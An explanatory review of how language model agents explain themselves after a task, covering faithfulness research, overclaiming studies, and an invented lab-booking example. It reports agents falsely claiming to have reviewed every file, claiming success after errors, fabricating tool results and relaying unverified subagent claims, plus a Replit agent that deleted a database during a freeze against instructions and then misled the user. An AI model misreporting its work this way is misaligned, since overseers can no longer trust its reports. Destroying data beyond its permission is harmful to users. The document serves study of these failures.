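# Self-explanations by language model agents after a dialogue: recounting the steps and checking the answer

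## What happens when an agent is asked to explain itself after a dialogue?

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a passage of text. An agent is a language model that acts over several turns, exchanging messages with a person or another model and often using tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Agents now write software, answer customers and make bookings, and people who depend on the results often want to know why an agent decided as it did. They can ask the agent, and its reply is called a self-explanation, an account of what it did and why. These accounts tend to be fluent and orderly, but an agent can recount every step accurately and still confidently defend a wrong decision.

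In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit wiped the database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze that should have ruled out any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands, "panicking in response to empty queries" and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval (Fortune, 2025). It also appeared to mislead him about recovering the data, telling him at first that a rollback would not work. A log can confirm the unauthorised commands but not the panic. The agent's explanation could not establish whether the data were gone, which probably mattered most to Lemkin, because only an attempted rollback could show that.

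### What the agent can read afterwards

In an agent, the model is surrounded by ordinary software, called a harness, that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

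The record that matters for a self-explanation is narrower. It consists of the messages and tool results that the model can still read when it writes its account. The context window limits this record. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text that a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. At each turn, the model receives the previous conversation plus the new message, and its response becomes part of the next turn's input. The window in Anthropic's current models holds up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

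An agent can still lose parts of the conversation history. When a conversation grows too long, compaction replaces its earlier turns with a summary. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's newer models keep that reasoning in the context window by default, but with older models the service removes it once the user sends a new message. Developers can also choose to remove it. An agent whose reasoning has been removed has to explain its decision without seeing what it wrote while deciding.

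### How the explanation comes about

When a user asks "Why did you choose that?" after a dialogue, the harness appends the question to the transcript and feeds the whole sequence to the model. For each token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which let later tokens draw on earlier ones. It stores these in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The model then generates the explanation in a loop, predicting one token at a time and appending it to the sequence, and the explanation ends when the loop stops. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes this loop in detail.

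When an agent explains a decision after a dialogue, the same model generates the explanation in the same way it generated the decision, but its input now includes the earlier answer. The model is continuing a text in which one speaker has made a choice and another has asked for the reasons, and a justification of that choice fits the text well. The explanation can also overturn the choice, but nothing in the procedure requires the model to work through the problem again before it writes.

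The most obvious source for an agent's explanation is the transcript. The agent can look up which messages it sent and what came back, but so could anyone else with the same text. Even a report that looks like self-knowledge may come from this source. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a dispute over temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choices. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the model's reports followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as well.

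The original computation may also have left an internal trace. Cached keys and values can carry information that is missing from the visible text, as an experiment in *MEMENTO* (2026) shows. The system summarizes its own reasoning and then hides that reasoning from later tokens, but each summary's cached states were computed while the full reasoning was still in view. When the researchers discarded those states and recomputed them from the prompt and summaries alone, accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Accuracy fell because the reasoning was missing during the recomputation. Recomputing the cache from the full text should restore essentially the same states, because each token's states depend only on the tokens up to that point. Compacting the text or stripping out the reasoning can therefore lose the internal trace as well as the readable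 record. The experiment does not show whether a model can put such a trace into words.

Finally, the model can reconsider the problem while it writes the explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a version of this called self-simulation, in which a model asked about its own behaviour internally computes the response it would give and bases its answer on that. The result may describe fairly well what the model would do now, but it need not reflect what happened earlier, and a good reason found this way may have played no part in the decision. Readers can't tell from the wording of a finished explanation which of these sources a given sentence came from.

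### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, concludes that it is a mistake to call a language model's account of its own output an "explanation". He starts from the usual meaning of the word in explainable AI research, which is a description grounded in the workings of the model: its structure, training data, weights, or the activations (internal signals) behind a particular output. He calls these mechanismal explanations. A standard example is LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

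When a model is asked to explain an output, O, it generates the explanation, E, through what Sarkar calls "simply another execution of the language model", a run of next-token predictions meant to satisfy the request. A mechanismal explanation of O would have to refer to the data, parameters or activations that produced O. If the model cannot access that information while generating E, then E cannot reflect it, and E is no better than O as a source of truth about the model. Sarkar grants that when a single prompt asks for both O and E, the request for an explanation can influence O and may even improve it, but E is still not grounded in the process that produced O. He rejects the phrase "post-hoc rationalisation" as too generous because it suggests some reflection on that process. He proposes "exoplanation" for a text, correct or incorrect, that stands outside the process it describes.

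He illustrates this with the case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were and named legal databases where he could supposedly find them. ChatGPT had not searched a legal database for either answer, although the second looked like a check of the first.

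The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the premise that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. Sarkar states it as a condition, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), who take up his argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*, state it as a fact. Without qualification, the premise is probably false. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted a word into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model could answer by working out afresh what it would have said, or by consulting what it had earlier represented internally as its next word. Altering those earlier representations made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the inserted word as its own, which suggests that it consults them to some extent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted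 a concept only into the cached states of a first turn, and a model with 32 billion parameters could sometimes detect it in the next turn.

These results refute the "theoretically impossible" claim, but most of Sarkar's practical warning still stands. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable, with models still usually failing. Noticing a planted concept is also very different from reporting why the model chose one option over another. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence on models' privileged access to their own states as mixed.

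Sarkar's standard is also demanding. People rarely mention neurons when they explain their own behaviour, as he points out, and their explanations work well enough for everyday purposes. A self-explanation can meet a more modest standard by giving the reasons that drove the decision. The agent might do this without introspection, by inferring the true reasons from the transcript as a careful outsider would. Such an explanation would fail Lindsey's test for introspection, which excludes anything a model could infer from its own earlier outputs, but it would still tell the user why the agent made the decision.

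### A wrong booking, correctly recounted

In an invented example, two agents are arranging a laboratory slot, one for a research group and one for the facility. The group's agent explains that a sample leaves the freezer at 9:00, needs four hours to thaw and must be used within two hours of thawing. The facility's agent offers 11:00, 14:00 and 16:00. The group's agent turns down 11:00, books 16:00 and receives a confirmation.

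The sample is ready at 13:00, four hours after 9:00, and becomes unusable two hours later, at 15:00. Only the 14:00 slot falls inside that window, so the agent has booked an hour too late.

A member of the group, who has not done this calculation, asks the agent to explain its choice. It replies that it relayed the thawing requirements, received three free slots, turned down 11:00 because the sample would still be frozen, and took 16:00 because it would be fully thawed by then. It adds that it is 95% sure the booking is right.

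The reply is faultless as procedural recall, meaning an account of the steps taken, because each message it mentions is in the transcript. But its conclusion is wrong. A validation, meaning a check that would probably fail if the conclusion were wrong, would reveal the error. For example, the agent could add four hours and two hours to 9:00 and compare the result with 16:00. Going over the steps again would not reveal the error, and neither would looking in the facility's database, since the reservation exists. Small changes to the story produce every combination of a right or wrong account with a right or wrong conclusion.

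| Slot booked | What the agent reports | Account of the steps | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | It asked for free slots and received three | Right | Right |
| 16:00 | It asked for free slots and received three | Right | Wrong |
| 14:00 | It also had the facility confirm the two-hour limit, though the log holds no such message | Wrong | Right |
| 16:00 | It also had the facility confirm the two-hour limit, though the log holds no such message | Wrong | Wrong |

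It takes a series of answers, not a single wrong one, to judge whether the agent's stated confidence of 95% is well calibrated, because a well-calibrated agent is still wrong in five of every 100 cases where it claims 95%. Some suspicion is reasonable, because in the group discussions that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed, agents that ended on a wrong answer still reported confidence near 90%.

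The transcript can't show whether the agent's stated reason drove its choice. The agent writes that it took 16:00 because the sample would have thawed, and this may be true. But the model may instead tend to pick the last item in a list, and would have booked whatever slot was there. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to intervene, for instance by reordering the slots and running the booking again.

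An explanation is faithful if the stated reasons match the real ones, whether or not the decision was good. If the agent considered only thawing, its explanation is faithful even though the booking is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that this can happen with predictions in general. Such an explanation would be useful because it lets a reader see that the two-hour limit is missing. Conversely, if an agent picked 14:00 because it was in the middle of the list but cited the thawing window, its choice would be right but its explanation would be unfaithful.

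Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot see whether it is faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define plausibility as coherence with human reasoning and understanding. They argue that training favours it over faithfulness. Models learn from trillions of tokens of human writing, which pushes them towards answers that a person might give. Later training rewards responses that human raters prefer, and raters can tell whether an explanation is coherent but cannot see the computation behind it.

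Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson when a doctor would recognise that the diagnosis is flawed. In the laboratory, a technician who has ruined samples before would question the mention of 16:00, while an administrator would probably file the same explanation without questioning it.

Explanations can sound insightful and still reveal little about how the judgment was made. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six frontier models match written answers to their authors, then told the models the correct matches and asked them to explain their reasoning. Across 603 sessions, the model that named the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The researchers counted words and phrases, such as those formed from "stereotype", so their measure captures vocabulary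 more than understanding. Their models had also just learned the right answer, which is a strong cue for self-criticism. The laboratory agent has no such cue, because nobody has told it that 16:00 is wrong and the last entry in its transcript before the user's question is a confirmed booking.

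## How accurately do agents recount what they did?

The laboratory agent had only a few messages to recount, and it got them all right. Agents with bigger jobs may read hundreds of files or run dozens of commands before they report back. The harness, not the agent, logs each tool call as it happens, so anyone with the log can check the agent's account.

A reader can compare an agent's report with its log in two ways. One is to take each claim in the report about what the agent did and look for an action in the log that supports it. The share of claims supported this way is the support rate. The reader can also list the consequential actions in the log, meaning those the user would want to know about, and check whether the report mentions each one. The share it mentions is the mention rate, and the rest are omissions.

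Suppose an agent reorganises a company's shared drive. The log holds 40 consequential actions, all of them moving, renaming or deleting files. The agent's report makes ten claims, of which nine match the log. Some claims, such as "I merged the three price lists", cover several actions, so the nine mention 12 of the 40. The support rate is 90% (9/10) and the mention rate is 30% (12/40). A manager who checked only the claims would probably be satisfied, even if the 28 unmentioned actions included deleting last year's contracts. The one false claim could also matter more than the nine true ones, for example if it was "I made a backup first".

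Either percentage can mislead on its own. An agent can reach 100% support by making a single true claim, and 100% mention by pasting in the whole log. Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. Opening a file is a minor step in fixing a bug but most of the job in reviewing that file.

### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents collections of files to review and compared what the agents claimed to have read with what they had opened. The researchers say an agent overclaims when its final response claims work that its transcript contradicts, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of the work.

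The study used five tasks. In three, the agent examined code: 100 files of a billing service, 100 files of infrastructure settings, and 221 files of a payments service that was due for release. The other two involved 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 documents. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and state how it had scoped its review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. Every collection fitted into the context window of every proprietary model in the study, and the largest took up 76% of the smallest of those windows.

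To check agents' claims against tool records, the researchers first identified the lines that occur in only one file of a collection. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result, either for the agent or for a subagent to which it had handed part of the work. Listing a file's name was not enough. The test is lenient, because an agent that saw only one such line out of hundreds in every file could not be marked as overclaiming. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had claimed full coverage, admitted the gap or not mentioned it. The honesty figures therefore depend on a model's reading of the reports, unlike the coverage figures, which come from mechanical matching.

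Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs by twelve models. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that it had skipped files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of account misleading. The table gives the rates by model, and its last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap unmentioned | Misleading in total |
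|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
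| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |

Models with similar totals can fail in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom falsely claimed full coverage but usually did not mention the gap, so a reader who checked only its claims would have missed most of the problem. Claude Opus 5 always reported on its coverage, but the report was false in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

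Agents also claimed a complete review about as often whether they had read less than a tenth of the material or nearly all of it. This suggests that they didn't overclaim mostly because they lost track of the last few files, since the claim should then have become rarer as agents left more unread.

The false claims were associated with worse reviews. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap let their readers know that the review was unfinished, but they missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find.

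In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers stress this rise, but users are still better off overall because misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

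These rates are not averages for agents in general. The researchers made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They also checked only claims about how much the agent had reviewed. An agent that wrongly says it read all 240 proofs may accurately describe the ones it did read, so the results don't show what share of the claims in the whole report are supported.

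Developers have found similar behaviour in their own models. Smyth and colleagues report that the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, the safety reports that accompany a release, include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

### How much of the work a report mentions

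Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured what agents leave out of their reports in ordinary use. They analysed 5,851 recorded sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. They treated the agent's final message as its report, used a language model to split it into claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Text-matching rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others.

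Omission averaged 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. This figure exaggerates how much a user misses, since it counts every tool call, including routine searches and file reads that few people would want listed. The matching rule inflates it further by crediting each claim with only one action, even a claim such as "I updated all twelve handlers." The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so even a flawless report of that length would leave 55 of 59 actions unmatched, an omission of 0.93. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe their figure as conservative because a lenient judge can only add to the actions that count as mentioned, which lowers omission, but the limit of one action per claim raises it.

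They also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. The lists had an average F1 score of 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and invented items lower the score. Short reports limit this score too, but it confirms that the final message gives readers little idea of how the work was done.

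A report that leaves a lot out also doesn't help readers identify the sessions that went badly. The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small to notice in a single report, but it is statistically significant, even though the paper's abstract describes omission as independent of later correction.

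The study provides less evidence on whether the log supported the agents' claims, because one of its two hand checks failed. The first check tested the extraction of plans from the agent's earlier messages, which a later analysis needed, and it passed with an F1 of 0.814. For the second, the researchers checked 99 claims against the log that the language model had already judged. They accepted 36 as supported, while the model had accepted 66. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Based on the model's verdicts, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusion from that number. The hand-coded sample can't provide a replacement figure for all claims, because it contained only those that the simple rules had failed to classify.

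One agent reported "All tests pass," but none of the twelve actions in its log ran a test, and the only commands were text searches through the test files. The tests might have passed if someone had run them, but the agent had no grounds for saying that they did. Another agent reported creating a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some configuration files.

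### Success reported after errors

Some agents report success even after receiving an explicit error message. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested for this with 477 task variants in simulated everyday applications such as email, shopping and music. Each variant put pressure on the agent, for instance through a corrupted file, a query limit or a message from someone in authority.

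In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a mailbox. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return an Amazon order. Its tool calls failed with authentication and API errors, but it wrote out what looked like tool results, including return numbers, and said the returns had gone through. A third task was to forward a return-label email, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file under the original file name, sent that, and reported sending the printable label, and it scored higher than the first on task completion.

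Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether each agent's report would materially mislead the user, given what the agent had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, 24.8% of reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro were misleading, compared with 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 had no misleading reports in 472 runs. For most models, more than half of the misleading reports contained a false statement, rather than an omission or evasive wording.

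The result for Claude Opus 5 is surprising given its record in the file reviews, where it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 100 runs. The two studies used different judges with different standards, which may explain some of the gap. The tasks also differ in what the agent can see, since a failed deletion puts an error message in the transcript, while a file the agent never opened leaves no entry.

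People who use agents for their own work also complain that agents misreport what they did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums for cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. "Execution misrepresentation", their term for this misreporting, was the fourth most common, with 679 failures (10.3%). One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it.

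The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, most of the large forums were about coding, and users don't complain about false reports they believe. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found essentially no correlation between the ranking of failures on Reddit and how often these users had met them. After reading short scenarios, the participants placed execution misrepresentation among the failures that are serious but hard to notice, which suggests that many false reports may go undetected.

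### Why an agent can misreport a log it can read

A shortage of context can't fully explain these errors, because the files in the review tasks fit in the context window. One difficulty is that many false reports concern something that didn't happen, which a log doesn't list. An agent that has skipped 14 of 240 proofs could discover this by comparing the list of files with its own tool calls, but it can write "I reviewed all the proofs" without doing so. The comparison gets harder as the log grows, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of turns in a run and how often the judge marked the report as misleading.

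After an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary may contain only a phrase like "reviewed the payments module", and the agent can no longer tell whether it opened three files or thirty. The summary is also the agent's own account of its work, so any error in it carries over into the final report.

Subagents create a similar problem, because the main agent may receive only a subagent's summary and have no record of the files the subagent skipped. In a system card that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This could be why Claude Fable 5 disclosed about a third of its remaining gaps when it worked without subagents but none when it had to use them. If so, the main agent made some of the false claims in that experiment because it trusted a bad summary, and nothing it could see contradicted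 them.

Completion reports also have a familiar form. A summary of a code change often ends with a line about passing tests, which makes "All tests pass" a likely continuation whether or not the agent ran any. Smyth and colleagues saw similar behavior when they asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, without marking the change, and then certified the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model had only one file to read, so neither length nor compaction can explain these errors.

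Training may strengthen the habit. If the people or programs that grade an agent see only its final message, a confident claim of completion can earn a better grade than an honest account of a gap. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues also offer a second explanation. If agents almost always finished their work during training, reporting completion and completing the task would have earned the same rewards, so the rewards would not have taught the model the difference. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

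An agent may also base its report on its plan, which is often still in the transcript. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. However, their measure produces part of this result automatically. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so a report can seem closer to the plan only if the agent has departed from it. The comparison also reduces each plan, log and report to a sequence of actions drawn from six broad types, and the median report contains only four claims. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents copy their plans into their reports, though the idea is plausible.

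### When recall is good

In the hand-checked coding sessions, the claims that the logs supported were each about a specific act that left its own record. One agent reported posting a review comment on a numbered pull request, and the log contained that exact command. Another said it had committed a merge resolution, and the log showed the merge, the edits and the commit. The unsupported claims tended to be about results the agent had never tested, or totals such as "added 62 new tests" when the log showed only a handful of edits. Reports on short sessions also covered a larger share of the actions. A user can put more trust in a specific claim such as "I deleted the file old_prices.csv" than in a broad one such as "I cleaned up all the outdated files", though even a specific claim can be false, as the invented Amazon returns show.

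Most of this evidence comes from tool-using tasks, and much of it from coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for other kinds of work to study, but one collection they considered recorded screen actions and none of the agent's prose. The reports in these studies are mostly final messages that the agents wrote as part of the task. Smyth and colleagues did not question their agents afterwards, so that the agents would be less likely to recognise a test. An agent that has overclaimed in its final message might correct itself when a user asks which files it opened, or it might defend the claim.

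Conversations may be easier to recount, because the steps are messages that both sides can reread, but the evidence for this is thin. In the closest test, from 2023, researchers ran a simulated town of 25 agents for two days and then interviewed them. When asked whether they knew particular residents, the agents gave answers with no basis in their stored memories in 6 of 453 cases. They did worse when they could elaborate. One agent correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, then added that the neighbour would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, apparently confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist in the model's training data. These agents answered from memories that the software retrieved for each question, so poor retrieval may explain some of their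 mistakes, and an agent with the full conversation in its context might avoid them.

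## Do the reasons an agent gives match what drove its decision?

The laboratory agent recounted its steps correctly, but its stated reason for booking 16:00 may have been wrong. It might have picked that slot only because it was the last in the list.

People also give reasons that don't match what drove their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. They knew which pair they had picked, so poor memory wasn't the problem. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using shared ideas about what usually makes someone act,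 and that outside observers with the same ideas tend to arrive at the same explanations.

### Causes that explanations leave out

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons match what drove its decision by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was (A). These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned them in their explanations and gave other reasons for the wrong answers. The models wrote these explanations before answering, a technique called chain of thought, so the experiment did not test explanations given after a decision.

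Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had small models answer questions and then explain their choices in a separate turn. Each question came with a sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option than without it. Depending on the model, between 0.4% and 6.4% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, mentioned the expert in 16.7% of cases where it had resisted the advice, but in only 3.1% of cases where it had followed it.

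These explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. But long explanations cause a different problem for this kind of test, because one that lists everything in the question will include the planted cause whether or not it affected the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examines the tradeoff between concise and comprehensive explanations in 75 models from 13 families, along with ways of gaming the scores.

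### What would have changed the decision

A model can also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a model might predict that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and then explain that it would have predicted low risk if the pressure had been 110.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judged such explanations by two criteria. A counterfactual is valid if the model changes its prediction on the altered input, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. If the model switches to low risk at 125, then 110 is valid but not minimal, and it would lead a doctor to greatly overestimate the reduction needed for a low-risk prediction. An answer of 130 would be worse, because the model would still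 predict high risk.

The researchers built three simplified datasets. The models had to predict a person's income from age and education, a house's price from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, or heart disease from four patient characteristics. Each dataset held every possible combination of the feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination to locate its decision boundary exactly, meaning where its prediction changed. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its prediction would flip, and tested the revised input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer could not influence the result.

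The seven models could usually flip their predictions, but only by changing the input far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 produced a valid counterfactual (a changed input that flips the prediction) every time. Its changes exceeded the smallest that would have worked by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different inputs in a dataset. When it had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, which tells a user almost nothing about how the model values houses.

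When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made the opposite error and often proposed changes that were too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. o3's valid answers were now very close to the boundary, but only around 40% of its answers were valid. Across all datasets, the models found a minimal counterfactual in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% without the instruction.

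Unstable predictions don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Neither the more capable models in the study nor those that reasoned at length were clearly better at the task, though all seven models tested are now at least a year old.

The test is harder than giving a true reason. A model could correctly report that blood pressure drove its prediction but fail to give the exact reading at which the prediction would change. The results are a good reason to distrust an agent that says "I would have chosen differently if the price had been $10 lower", but they don't show that price was irrelevant. Users can often check such a claim by changing the price and running the task again in a new conversation.

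### Whether the stated reasons are enough

An explanation may name a real influence but leave out others that mattered just as much. Researchers call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output.

The classical test applies to explanations that consist of words picked out of the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from DeYoung and colleagues:

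sufficiency = s(x) − s(x^R)

Here s(x) is the model's score for its original prediction given the whole input, and s(x^R) is its score for the same prediction given only the selected words. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive with a score of 0.90 and selects "superb acting" as its reason. If the score is still 0.85 with only those two words, the difference is 0.05 and the words account for most of the prediction. If the score drops to 0.40, the model must have relied on something else in the review. Lower values are therefore better, despite the name.

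*Mind the Gap* examined extractive explanations like these and counterfactual ones in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The explanations largely agreed with human judgments, but the reasoning they suggested still differed from the models' actual reasoning.

An agent's explanation is usually free text, so researchers can't test it by deleting the rest of the input. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, instead have the model write other inputs that would fit the same explanation, then compare its answers to them with its original answer. In the laboratory, the agent would write several requests that the explanation "I took 16:00 because the sample would have thawed by then" would fit. If it booked 16:00 for all of them, the explanation would be sufficient by this test. If it sometimes booked 14:00, something missing from the explanation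 must have affected its choice.

The result depends on which alternative inputs the test includes. The researchers prove that if the model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, the explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For instance, the thawing explanation might be sufficient among requests where 16:00 is the only afternoon slot, but not among requests with several. Letting the model choose the inputs favours it, because the test then uses the model's own interpretation of what the explanation covers. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did little better.

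An insufficient explanation can still be partly true. If the laboratory agent considered thawing but also preferred late slots, its stated reason would fail this test, but the user would still learn something true about the decision from it.

### Predicting the next decision from the explanation

A partly true explanation should still help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and their results are more encouraging. They point out that tests with planted hints stop working as models learn to ignore the hints, because an explanation can't leave out an influence that wasn't there. Their own test doesn't need planted hints, because any model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

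A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar case that differs in one or two features. It has to predict how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered, which they call the normalized simulatability gain:

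gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or one third, which means the explanations removed a third of its errors. A gain of 1 would mean the predictor was always right with explanations, and a negative gain would mean they made its predictions worse. Dividing by the room for improvement lets us compare cases where the predictor had different accuracy without explanations.

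The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered health, business and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations were most useful for predicting diabetes diagnoses, with an average gain of 42.8%, and least useful for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

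Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model listed and between 6% and 9% for the proprietary ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it follows the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. This case looks like a hidden bias, but bias doesn't seem to be the main cause overall. In predictions of income, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Models may have difficulty describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

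Explanations also look worse than they are when a model answers the same question inconsistently. The researchers estimated that, given this randomness, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but probably less than half.

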